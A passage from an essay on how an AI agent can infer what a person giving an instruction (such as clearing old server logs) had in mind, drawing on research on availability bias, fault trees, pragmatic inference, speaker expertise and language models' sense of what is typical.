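A second experiment by Kominsky and colleagues complicates the point about failures. This time they told participants either only what made the tool better or only what made it worse. Hearing what made it better shifted first thoughts in every age group, while hearing what made it worse had no effect in any group, including adults.

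If that holds generally, merely knowing that open files cause trouble would not stop an administrator from thinking of them, but having an idea of how the job goes when it goes well would turn her thoughts away from trouble. Most people who ask for something probably have such an idea, since they want the result. But the effect may be weak for a task with no clear picture of success, such as "see what's wrong with this server". The flubbing experiment can't settle this, because its grades told participants both what was good and what was bad.

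### Everyday routines

Premise 1 is best supported for the ordinary steps of a familiar activity. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students to list what people usually do on occasions such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a doctor. The students largely agreed on the central steps, such as sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving in a restaurant. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of a routine a script.

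Lieber's housekeeper and servant share a script for buying meat, which includes bringing back the change. Similarly, an agent can assume that an administrator who asks it to delete old logs knows they can't be read afterward.

The restaurant script describes a meal that goes to plan, with no step for sending back the wrong dish. The students were asked for the usual steps, so they may have thought of wrong dishes and left them out because they don't happen at most meals. The script therefore adds little to the evidence that people overlook failures.

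### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each type of cause. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed some branches from a fault tree for a car that fails to start, to see whether people would notice. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three researchers, gives the main figures.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions with three named branches missing. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

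Students who fully allowed for a missing branch would have moved its share to "all other problems", but few came close to doing so. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap | "Other" as people estimated it | Part of the missing share they moved |
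| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column is the rise in "other" divided by the share of the missing branches. In the first row, "other" rose by 6.2 points, and the missing branches had accounted for 39.

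Students who saw the full tree attributed nearly 20% of failures to the starting system, so they did not think it was a rare cause. Students who did not see that branch attributed only 14% to all unnamed causes combined, which is less than the starting system's share alone. People can evidently give too little weight to a circumstance they would consider frequent when something directs their attention elsewhere. The pull towards the ideal can't easily explain this, because every branch of the tree is a failure.

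Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether trust in the diagram could explain the students' underestimate. If an expert draws a tree without an ignition branch, people might infer that ignition faults are uncommon. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and could not trace any of the underestimate to credibility. The main cause was availability, meaning how easily people could call the missing causes to mind. Unclear boundaries between the categories also contributed.

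With the same branches missing, mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and students moved 16%. These figures suggest a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely. So expertise probably reduces the bias without removing it.

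The same study suggests that simply telling requesters to think harder may backfire. People asked to list more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked to list fewer. The longer list was harder to produce, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. In later experiments, this reliance on ease of recall appeared mainly among people who knew less about the subject.

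A request form could act like a shortened fault tree. If it asks for the age of the files and the space needed, an administrator who fills it in may give less thought to open files than one who writes a message from scratch. That is an extrapolation, since the experiments measured the percentages people assigned to causes, not what people thought of while giving an instruction. The researchers also didn't check the percentages against repair records. Even with the full tree in front of them, the mechanics attributed 41% of failures to the battery, while the students attributed 26% to it.

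### The requester's own history

Even if premise 1 were perfectly true and people thought of circumstances exactly as often as they had met them, an agent with accurate records could still misjudge which circumstances a requester had in mind, because each requester has met only a small part of what the records cover.

If the 3% of clean-up requests that involve a legal hold are spread evenly, an administrator who has requested 20 clean-ups has a 54% chance of never having encountered a hold. For an administrator who has requested 100, the chance is about 5%. Both administrators contribute to the same pooled figure, but when a hold comes up, it is much more likely to be new to the one with fewer requests.

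Holds may also be concentrated in a few companies. Suppose that every company makes the same number of requests, but one in ten has holds on 30% of its clean-ups and the rest never have any. The overall rate is still 3%, but every request that involves a hold comes from a company where holds are routine. An administrator there who has requested 20 clean-ups has almost certainly encountered one. An agent that took 3% to mean "unfamiliar to the requester" would be wrong nearly every time it found a hold. To apply premise 2, the agent therefore needs to know both how common a circumstance is overall and how it is distributed among requesters.

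Personal experience can also mislead the requester. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. Careless drivers who make many trips without an accident conclude that they are skilled. An administrator who has deleted open log files several times without a crash may likewise have stopped thinking about open files, even if the company's records show that such deletions often cause trouble.

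People also learn about events they have never experienced, and what they read is a poor sample. Slovic and colleagues describe studies where students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the yearly US deaths from various causes. The estimate was 183 for botulism, which actually killed about 2 people, and about 1,500 for diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had much the same bias. They ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths a newspaper reported predicted people's estimates well, even after the researchers allowed for the true frequencies. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since editors also print what readers already care about.

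People's beliefs show the same reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme found in web text. This bias also works against the pull towards the ideal. For example, people think botulism is far more common than it is, even though it is far from ideal.

### What the agent can still infer

The second half of the conclusion, that requesters probably did not picture rare circumstances, therefore needs an exception for dramatic ones. An administrator may think of attacks whenever she gives out access, even if she has never lost a server to one. The inference is more reliable for rare, undramatic circumstances, because people have little reason, from experience or the news, to think of them.

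The first half also holds for the ordinary steps of a task and for common, harmless circumstances. It is weakest for common, undramatic failures. Suppose 30% of clean-ups turn up compressed files from a retired program and another 30% turn up a log that some program still has open. An agent should set a lower typical-use prior for the open log, although both are equally common, because a clean-up with an open log is further from the one the administrator would like.

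The studies show the direction of this correction but not its size, since the pull towards the ideal varied so much between quantities. They therefore don't support lowering the estimate by a fixed amount for every unwelcome circumstance. A reasonable rule is for the agent to start from how often a circumstance occurs, lower the estimate moderately for dull failures, and leave it alone or raise it for failures that are dramatic or that the requester has recently experienced.

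## What the wording of a request says about an unusual case

So far the agent has used only the fact that the request doesn't mention the circumstance. The words the requester chose are also evidence. "Clear the old logs" and "Please go through the log folder and remove each of the older files individually" are requests for nearly the same thing, but an agent who receives the second may wonder what is different about this server.

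### Plain and laboured wording

In *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), the linguist Stephen Levinson described a few rules of thumb that let listeners get more out of a sentence than its words literally state. Two of them apply to instructions:

- If a speaker describes something simply, listeners take it to be the stereotypical case.
- If a speaker describes something in a marked way, meaning at more length or in odder words than necessary, listeners take it to be unusual.

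In an example linguists often use, "She stopped the car" suggests that she pressed the brake pedal, while "She caused the car to stop" suggests that she did something else, such as pulling the handbrake.

By the first rule, "clear the old logs" means the usual files, deleted in the usual way. Lieber's housekeeper relies on the same rule when she says "fetch some soupmeat" and expects the usual cut. The agent can infer that the requester probably pictured an ordinary clean-up, as the base rates also suggested.

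By the second rule, the administrator's laboured request suggests that she has something unusual in mind, but it doesn't show what. She may want someone to look at each file because a few are under a hold. She may remember a script that once deleted too much. Or she may write all her requests like this.

The agent can tell that wording is laboured only if it knows what people would normally write. If the company's ticket form produces "remove each of the older files individually" for every clean-up, the phrase doesn't indicate anything unusual.

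### The rational speech act model

An agent can use the rational speech act model to calculate how much weight to give the wording when it conflicts with the base rates, which Levinson's rules don't cover. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model in three steps. In the formulas, s is a possible state of the world, u is what the speaker says, and P(s) is the prior probability of s.

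1. A literal listener rules out every state in which the words are false and keeps the prior for the rest: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × (1 if u is true in s, otherwise 0).
2. A speaker who knows the state prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it, and that take little effort: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best option.
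3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to the state, by asking how likely the speaker would have been to choose them in each state: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s).

The third step is to apply Bayes' rule, as in the calculation for a silent request, but the agent now considers how likely the requester was to use these words instead of how likely they were to leave something out.

Suppose an administrator writes, "Some of the old logs can go," and the only alternative was "All the old logs can go." Suppose also that there are only two possible states, one in which all the old logs can go and one in which only some can. There is no penalty for using either sentence, and α is 2.

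First, suppose the two states are equally likely. "Some" is literally true in both, because if all the logs can go, some can, so the literal listener stays at 50% for each. When all the logs can go, "all" would lead the literal listener to give that state a probability of 1, and "some" would lead to 0.5. Without costs, the speaker's formula raises these numbers to the power α, which makes them 1 and 0.25, so she writes "some" 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the time. When only some can go, "some" is the only true option, so she always writes it. The pragmatic listener compares 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and gives "all can go" a probability of 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. This matches the ordinary understanding of "some" as "not all".

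Suppose the agent knows that on 95% of servers all the old logs can be deleted. After hearing "some", the literal listener is still 95% sure that they can all be deleted. The administrator therefore loses little by writing "some" instead of "all" when both are true, and by the same calculation she does so about 47% of the time. The pragmatic listener compares 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.45 with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and concludes that there is a 90% probability that all the logs can be deleted.

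An agent that followed this result would probably delete everything. Scontras and colleagues point out that in the model, a strong enough prior can outweigh what the choice of words suggests. Deleting everything still seems wrong, because an administrator who writes "some" is presumably hinting at an exception.

### Doubting the usual prior

In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) tested whether people interpret "some" this way. Sixty people first estimated what would happen in 90 everyday situations, such as how many of 15 marbles would sink in a pool. Two other groups of 120 then read a witness's statement, such as "Some of the marbles sank", and judged how many had sunk.

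The basic model predicted that people who were nearly certain all the marbles would sink would still think so after reading the statement. But they mostly concluded that not all had sunk. Their prior beliefs affected their conclusions, but far less than the model predicted.

Degen and colleagues explain this by letting the listener doubt the prior itself. Their pragmatic listener considers two possibilities: that the usual prior applies, or that the situation is "wonky" and every state is equally likely. If w stands for whether the situation is wonky, the last step becomes:

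L1(s, w | u) ∝ S1(u | s, w) × P(s | w) × P(w)

The model fitted people's answers best when α was 2 and the listener started with a 50% chance that the situation was wonky. With those values, its mean squared error in predicting the number of objects was 2.15, compared with 14.53 for the basic model.

In the log-file example, the pragmatic listener now has four combinations to compare. The 50% applies to all of them, so it cancels out.

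| | All the logs can go | Only some can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual prior applies | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Usual prior does not apply | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The four numbers add up to 1.10. The "all" column adds up to 0.55, so the chance that all the logs can be deleted is about 50%, down from the basic model's 90%. The chance that the usual prior does not apply is 0.60/1.10, or about 55%. An agent with these probabilities should look for the logs that must be kept before it deletes any.

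The result depends on how likely the agent initially thinks it is that the usual prior doesn't apply. If it starts at 10%, the chance that all the logs can be deleted is still 81%. The 50% figure came from an online experiment in which people read odd statements, and an agent that mostly handles ordinary requests might reasonably start lower.

In a final experiment, another 60 people judged whether the objects themselves were normal. As the model predicted, "some" made the objects seem abnormal when people had expected either nearly all or hardly any of them to be affected. But Degen and colleagues leave open whether listeners are revising their view of the objects, of the event, of what the speaker believes, or of how the speaker uses language.

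An agent needs to know why the administrator wrote "some". She may know about a hold, wrongly believe that another team still needs a few of the files, or be a cautious writer who avoids the word "all". In *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, He and Kaiser extend the model so that the listener can doubt the shared background, the speaker's rationality in choosing words, or both.

### Paying the cashier

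The word "some" was odd because it was weaker than it needed to be. A request can also be odd because it includes something people normally leave unsaid. A listener can conclude from this that the case is unusual, which Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) call an atypicality inference in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*.

In one of the 24 stories, John comes home from the grocery store and his roommate tells someone, "He paid the cashier!" Almost everyone pays, so the remark seems pointless unless John usually doesn't. Some readers saw the remark and others didn't, and both groups rated how often John normally pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The experiment had three versions, each with 700 people, that differed only in emphasis.

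| Form of the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

All three drops were statistically significant, but the plain remark had less than half the effect of the other two. The drop also depended on the remark being redundant. When the story had already explained that John was usually broke and didn't pay, the remark with the exclamation mark lowered the rating only slightly, from 48.0 to 45.7. Across the stories, ratings generally fell further for events that people had initially thought more habitual.

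The basic speech act model can't explain why emphasis matters so much. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite a proof that the model can't produce inferences of different strengths from sentences with the same literal meaning, and "He paid the cashier" is true in the same situations with or without an exclamation mark. The model therefore can't explain part of Levinson's second rule either. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest adding an assumption that listeners are more likely to notice and remember an emphatic remark.

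### "Hey, guess what"

Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, repeated the test on a much larger scale and got the opposite result for plain remarks. They first had 330 people judge how likely various events are in general, to find events that people agree are typical or atypical. Another 575 people then read very short dialogues based on 450 sets of these events. In one, a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss, then either says nothing more or adds "She meant it" or "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Participants judged how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss.

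With "hey, guess what", people thought Anahita was less likely to mean it in general, which is the atypicality inference. With the plain remark, they thought she was more likely to mean it, apparently because they took it as a report that she had meant it once and so probably does at other times.

Chi and colleagues suggest that the earlier stories may have prompted the inference. Those stories had long backgrounds that mentioned what was typical for the character, whereas the new dialogues had almost no background. This is plausible but untested. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because everyone in the main experiment had passed a test of understanding implied meaning that had a pass rate of only 57%. The choice of events may also matter. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose events that people rated as highly habitual, while an event could enter the newer study if two out of three people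 called it likely.

The two studies disagree less than it appears. Both found that emphasis produces a clear atypicality inference and that a plain remark produces a much weaker one or none. They also partly agree about unusual events. Chi and colleagues found that mentioning an unusual event, such as Anahita being in tears, made it seem more typical of her, with or without emphasis. Chi and colleagues contrast this with the 2022 study, but two of its three experiments also found a small rise in perceived typicality when the speaker mentioned a non-habitual event, such as John buying apples.

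Chi and colleagues also found that the atypicality inference was stronger when it was unflattering, which they call snark. Anahita, for example, comes across as insincere. If an administrator writes, "And this time, leave the current logs alone!", her emphasis probably reflects something unusual, but that may be the last agent's mistake rather than anything about this server.

### Who draws the inference

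The average drop of 13 points for "He paid the cashier!" could mean that every reader revised their opinion slightly, or that some revised it a lot and others not at all. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analyse data that suggest the second. The data come from an earlier study in which 193 people read stories with redundant remarks and explained their ratings. In 50% of the 1,056 responses, the reader concluded that the event was unusual for the person in the story. In 43.3% they saw nothing unusual, and in 6.7% they considered the idea and rejected it. The share who drew the inference ranged from 15% to 71% across stories.

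People who scored higher on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of reasoning, drew the inference more often. Liu and Demberg built a computer model to explain this. The simulated reader starts with the literal meaning, finds it uninformative, and looks for an explanation that would make the remark worth saying. For example, if the remark is that someone "ate there!" about a restaurant, that person might usually go only for drinks. The reader searches until it finds an explanation or gives up, and Liu and Demberg assume that people with higher Raven's scores keep looking for longer.

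The model correctly predicted whether a person would draw the inference 57.3% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a version that treated all people and stories alike. This is weak support, because always guessing that the person would draw it would have been right 56.7% of the time. That figure is based on Liu and Demberg's way of counting, which includes people who considered the idea and rejected it among those who drew the inference.

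If only about half of readers draw the inference, a redundant remark is an unreliable way to tell someone that a case is unusual. A requester who needs the agent to know about a hold will probably mention it explicitly.

### What language models take to be typical

An AI agent can notice that a remark is redundant only if it knows what people normally leave unsaid. Chi and colleagues tested this knowledge in ten language models from five families, using three ways of getting an answer, for 28 configurations in all. They measured how well each model agreed with people about which events are likely, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

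Only one configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 set to reason before answering, scored above 0.4 on both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51). Some of the disagreement may come from the human answers, since each was a majority vote among only three people.

Many of the models' answers also changed when Chi and colleagues moved the same event from a general question into a dialogue about a named person, without adding any remark about the event. GPT-5.4 with reasoning was again the only configuration to give the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

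Only 6 of the 28 configurations drew both inferences at a statistically significant level, judging typical events less typical and unusual events more typical after "hey, guess what". Five of the six reasoned before answering, and most were the larger models in their families. Models that agreed more with people about what is typical also tended to draw more of the inferences.

These results give an agent a reason not to rely only on its own sense of what is normal when it sets a typical-use prior, particularly if it answers without reasoning first. They may not apply to the newest models. Of the five model families tested, GPT-5.4 was the most recent and the only one whose weights are not public, so the other four may be poor guides to current commercial agents. The events tested were also everyday ones that people in the United States might experience in a year, such as thanking a boss.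 A model could be better or worse at judging server maintenance than at judging these.

### What an over-detailed request shows

The experiments used reports about other people, not instructions. People have little reason to report that John paid the cashier unless it is news. But someone who asks an agent to "clear the old logs, and don't delete the current ones" has an obvious reason to add the second part, because deleting the current logs would be harmful and a reminder takes almost no effort. The atypicality inference is therefore probably weaker for instructions than for reports, although none of these studies tested this.

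An agent can safely conclude that the requester had a stated detail in mind, unless it came from a form or template. It should be more careful about concluding that the case is unusual. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of clean-ups are unusual in a way the requester knows about, that 40% of those requesters write in unusual detail, and that 10% of all other requesters do so out of habit. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 detailed ones would involve an unusual case and 95 an ordinary one, so a detailed request has a 17% chance of involving an unusual case. Most detailed requests are still ordinary, but 17% is over three times the original 5%, which may justify a quick check before deleting anything.

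The requester's own habits can change this a lot. If this administrator adds so much detail to only 1% of her ordinary requests, the chance rises to about 68%. Odd wording means less when the requester has trouble with the language, so an agent should read less into the phrasing of a request from someone writing in a second language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people heard implausible sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". They were more likely to assume that the speaker had meant "to the daughter" when the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

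A detailed request doesn't show that the requester considered everything, either. Suppose an administrator lists four kinds of file to leave alone but doesn't include files under a hold. Her care makes it more likely that she thought of the hold, but also more likely that she would have listed it if she had. If 40% of such careful requesters have an existing hold in mind and 95% of those would list it, the chance that she had it in mind, given that she didn't list it, is 0.02/0.62, or about 3%. For a requester who writes only "clear the old logs", a 20% prior and a 50% chance of mentioning the hold gave 11%. The long list therefore makes it less likely that the requester had allowed for the hold, provided that a hold is the kind of thing she would have listed.

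## Expert and unusual requesters

The typical-use prior describes the average requester, but some people are far from average. A records specialist who deals with legal holds every week might write "clear the old logs", and so might a new employee who has never worked on a server. An agent that uses the same prior for both will badly misjudge which circumstances at least one of them had in mind.

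### How experts differ from the average

An expert can depart from the average in three ways:

- They picture more circumstances. The records specialist thinks of holds because she spends her days looking after files that are under one.
- They leave more unsaid, because what they know seems too obvious to mention.
- Their ordinary case is a different one. Most administrators may picture a folder of worthless files, while the specialist pictures one that is half evidence.

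Experts picture more circumstances and leave more of them unsaid, and both differences change the log-file calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of experts whose servers have a hold have it in mind, and that 30% of those mention it. Then 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 of these experts have the hold in mind without mentioning it, and another 0.10 don't have it in mind. If an expert doesn't mention the hold, the chance that they had it in mind is 0.63/0.73, or about 86%, compared with 2.4% for the average requester.

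| Requester | Has the hold in mind | Would mention it if so | Had it in mind, given silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Leaves more unsaid | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Pictures more | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| Expert (both) | 90% | 30% | 86% |

Neither change is enough on its own. If experts knew about holds but mentioned them as reliably as everyone else, an expert who didn't mention this one would still be slightly more likely than not to have missed it.

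How much an expert leaves out depends on who she thinks will read the request. Clark and Murphy (1982) point out in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that people design what they say for particular listeners. For example, someone can point at an empty chair and say "That woman is named Veronica" if the listeners saw who had been sitting there. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes an experiment by Isaacs and Clark (1987) in which people described postcards of New York scenes. They used bare place names once they believed the listener was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when the listener was not.

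The 30% figure therefore applies to an expert who thinks the agent is an expert too. If she thinks of it as a basic tool, she may mention the hold as often as anyone else would, and the figure is then 47% when she doesn't mention it. People do seem to adjust to computers in this way. In another experiment from the same paper, people reused a computer's own words more when its start-up screen made it look basic rather than advanced. An agent can get some idea of what a requester thinks of it from how much she has explained in earlier requests.

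Experts ordinarily deal with different cases than other people do, so the same word can refer to something different when they use it. British listeners tended to think of a car's engine cover when they heard "bonnet" in a British accent, and of a hat when they heard it in an American accent. The effect persisted when researchers made the word accent-neutral and only the surrounding words had an accent, so the listeners were apparently considering who was speaking. Similarly, a records specialist may use "old" for files past their legal retention period, while most administrators mean files more than a month old.

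An expert can also miss something because the cases she usually deals with are different. Suppose every server the specialist has worked on refuses to delete held files. She knows all about holds, but has never needed to consider whether a clean-up would delete the files under them. If she requests a clean-up on a server without that protection, she may not have realized that it could delete held files.

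### Whether experts picture more

The 90% is an assumption that the evidence only partly supports. In the fault-tree study, mechanics allowed for more of the missing causes than students did, but still for less than half of them, even though cars were their field. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of the book *How People Learn*, describes research in which chess masters and lower-ranked players both searched widely and deeply through the possible moves. None of them covered every possibility, but the masters considered better moves.

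An expert administrator may likewise think of about as many circumstances as anyone else, but more important ones. A hold matters a great deal, so the prior for experts should still be higher than for the average requester, though probably not close to 100%. If only 60% of experts had the hold in mind, and 30% of those mentioned it, the chance that an expert who didn't mention it had it in mind would be 0.42/0.82, or about 51%.

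### Unusual requesters who are not experts

Novices picture fewer circumstances. If 5% of novices have an existing hold in mind and 90% of those would mention it, the chance that a novice who doesn't mention a hold has one in mind is 0.005/0.955, or about 0.5%. The chance for an average requester was already only 2.4%, so learning that the requester is a novice changes the estimate little.

A requester's inexperience matters much more for things that nearly everyone knows. Suppose 95% of requesters know that deleted logs can't be recovered, and only 5% of those would mention it. The chance that a silent requester knows is about 95%. If only 40% of novices know, and the same share of those would mention it, the chance for a silent novice is 39%. An agent should therefore look for signs of expertise when it finds something rare, and for signs of inexperience when it is relying on something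 obvious.

People seem to allow for inexperience when they explain an omission. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes an experiment in which a speaker looked in a refrigerator and said "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker. The comparison is loose, because those speakers lacked fluency in a language, while a novice administrator lacks knowledge of a task.

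A requester of ordinary skill can still be unusual because their system is non-standard. Perhaps one server in a thousand keeps the settings for its payment software in the log folder. Finding them there will surprise an agent but not the administrator who put them there. Another administrator may have inherited the server and never opened the folder. A third may have worked on no other server and assume that all servers are set up this way, so she has the settings in mind but sees no reason to mention them.

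General records of log clean-ups would be of little use here, because hardly any of the requests in them would involve a server like this one.

### Why one average prior fails

Suppose experts make up 5% of the requesters who face a hold, and the rest match the original average figures. Out of 10,000 such requesters:

| | Experts | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face a hold | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
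| Don't mention it | 365 | 7,790 | 8,155 |
| Don't mention it but had it in mind | 315 | 190 | 505 |

The chance that a silent requester had the hold in mind is 505/8,155, or about 6%. That average is correct for the whole group, but it is 80 percentage points too low for an expert and more than double the correct figure for anyone else. Experts make up under 5% of the silent requesters but 62% of those who had allowed for the hold. An agent that applies the average to everyone will therefore usually underestimate the chance that the people who know most about holds had allowed for one.

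Raising the prior would make the estimate worse for the other 95% of requesters. The agent needs evidence from this requester's wording, history or role that distinguishes them from the average requester.

Evidence favours "expert" by 10 to 1 if it is ten times as common among experts as among others. Before any such evidence, the odds that a silent requester is an expert are 365 to 7,790, or about 1 to 21. Multiplying by ten makes them 10 to 21, which is a 32% chance. The agent then weights the two estimates by how likely each kind of requester is:

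0.32 × 86% + 0.68 × 2.4% ≈ 29%

Evidence that favours "expert" by 100 to 1 raises the chance that the requester is an expert to 82%, and the chance that they had the hold in mind to about 72%. Strong evidence is needed because so few requesters are experts.

### Kinds of individual evidence

Vocabulary is usually the easiest evidence to get, but it is among the weakest. "Purge the rotated logs past retention" sounds like an experienced administrator, but anyone can copy a sentence from a guide. If experts are three times as likely as other requesters to write this way, the chance that the requester had the hold in mind rises from 6% to only about 13%.

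A requester's role is better evidence that they had a circumstance in mind if their job involves it. A records manager probably hears about every legal hold, but a senior programmer may know a lot about computers without ever having dealt with the company's lawyers.

Past requests can be even stronger evidence. Suppose this requester once left a hold out of a request and, when the agent told her about it, replied, "I know, I've allowed for that." On the figures above, this would happen in 63% of experts' requests that involve a hold and in 2% of other people's. One such honest reply favours "expert" by more than 30 to 1 and raises the chance that she has the present hold in mind to about 52%. Some legal rules also rank a person's own history above general custom.

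The requester may also mention a related rare fact, for example that the company is being sued. Even if she isn't an expert, this is direct evidence about whether she has the hold in mind. Suppose that, among requesters who don't mention the hold, those who have it in mind are 30 times as likely to mention the lawsuit as those who don't. The chance that she has it in mind then rises from 6% to about 66%. Evidence of expertise would need a ratio of nearly 70 to 1 to raise the chance as much. But she may have read about the lawsuit in the news and never connected it with this server.

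Several signs of expertise may provide only as much evidence as one. Technical vocabulary, a technical job title and a terse style all tend to come with technical experience, so an agent that multiplies their weights together counts the same evidence three times. It might conclude that the evidence favors expertise by 100 to 1 when the correct ratio is 10 to 1, and so greatly overestimate the probability that the requester is an expert.

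### General expertise and knowledge of this hold

A senior database engineer who joined the company last week may be the most skilled person on the team but not have received the lawyers' notice of the hold. The office assistant who forwarded the notice knows about the hold, even if she knows nothing about servers. An agent that judged them by general expertise would wrongly assume that the engineer knew about the hold and the assistant didn't.

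The same thing can happen among specialists. Suppose the agent is certain that a requester is a highly skilled administrator, but only half of such administrators work with holds, and the others are no more aware of them than average. If the requester doesn't mention the hold, the chance that they had it in mind is 0.65/1.55, or about 42%. That is only about half of the 86% for an expert on holds.

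Even if the agent is certain that she is an expert on holds, there is a 14% chance that she missed this one. Evidence that she knows about this particular hold can lower that chance toward zero. If she wrote to the lawyers about it yesterday, the agent needs to know very little about her career.

An expert may also have allowed for a circumstance less specifically than it seems. Her experience makes it likely that she expects any clean-up to skip files under legal hold. But an agent would need evidence about this particular hold to conclude that she knows the lawyers have copied the files to an archive and wants the originals deleted.

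### Starting from one's own knowledge

When an agent has just found the hold, its own knowledge can distort its judgement of what the requester knows. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued in a 1999 review that people estimate what others know by starting from their own knowledge and adjusting for the other person, and that they tend to adjust too little. *The Projective Way of Knowing* makes the same argument more briefly. Assuming that other people know what you know is generally a useful shortcut, but people often use it uncritically.

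*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions and, over several rounds, estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Their own knowledge consistently affected their estimates. But knowing a subject also helps. Education researchers have found that teachers new to a topic struggle to predict what their students will find difficult.

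Three experiments in *Predicting others' knowledge* support the view that people weigh the available cues by how informative they are, rather than automatically starting from themselves. On this view, people's own knowledge is just one cue, and better cues can outweigh it. Isaacs and Clark's postcard experiment fits this view, since speakers changed their descriptions once they had a good cue about where the listener came from.

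The two accounts lead to much the same advice for an agent. It should start its estimate from what requesters of this kind usually have in mind, and give almost no weight to its own knowledge of the hold.

### Listeners and an unreliable speaker

Evidence about a person can also change what their wording means. In *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tracked the eye movements of 31 people as they followed recorded instructions such as "Pick up the tall cup." Each display held four objects, including a tall cup and a tall pitcher. Listeners normally identify the tall cup sooner if there is also a short cup, because a speaker wouldn't need to say "tall" if there were only one cup.

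Fifteen participants heard an ordinary speaker and made this inference. The other 16 were told that the speaker had an "impairment that caused language and social problems". Their speaker also made mistakes, such as calling a toothbrush a hairbrush, and added a description in 197 of the 234 places where a plain name would have been enough. For these participants, the short cup made no difference. They still responded to the literal meaning of "tall" as quickly as the others did, so they were not simply confused.

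For size words like "tall", the difference between the groups was statistically significant across participants but not across the objects tested, so it may not hold for other objects. In a follow-up, Grodner and Sedivy left out the story about an impairment and the other explicit signs that the speaker was unreliable. They found no sign that over-description alone weakened the inference.

Later work suggests that a speaker's behaviour alone can disrupt listeners' usual inference if it is odd in several ways. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a 2021 experiment by Gardner and colleagues in which listeners received no description of the speaker, who sometimes said too much, sometimes too little, and mislabelled objects. The usual inference was no longer detectable. According to *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, this effect requires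 enough exposure to the speaker's habits. One strangely worded request is therefore probably not enough reason to interpret a requester differently.

These listeners stopped drawing a conclusion from the wording without drawing the opposite one. If an agent learns that a requester mentions and omits things haphazardly, it should move its estimate from 2.4% back towards the 20% prior. It has no reason to raise it to 86%, because an erratic style is not evidence that she knows about holds.

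Evidence about what a speaker knows is itself relevant to interpreting what they say. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, had people read sentences containing "some" in contexts where the speaker either should have known or merely might have known whether "all" was true. Readers immediately drew different inferences in the two cases. An agent should likewise interpret a requester's silence about a hold differently depending on whether the lawyers would have told that requester about it.

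### Inferring expertise from wording and typing

Software can already estimate a user's expertise to some extent. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that does this for each question a person types into a chatbot. A language model receives the question and a summary of how the person typed it, including the time between keystrokes, typing speed and number of corrections. By default, it also receives ten of the person's other questions, each labelled with how expert the person felt when asking it.

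The test used 1,270 questions from 40 people, mostly university students, with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. For each question, the participants rated their own expertise on a five-level scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The system's estimates differed from these ratings by an average of 0.398 levels (the mean absolute error).

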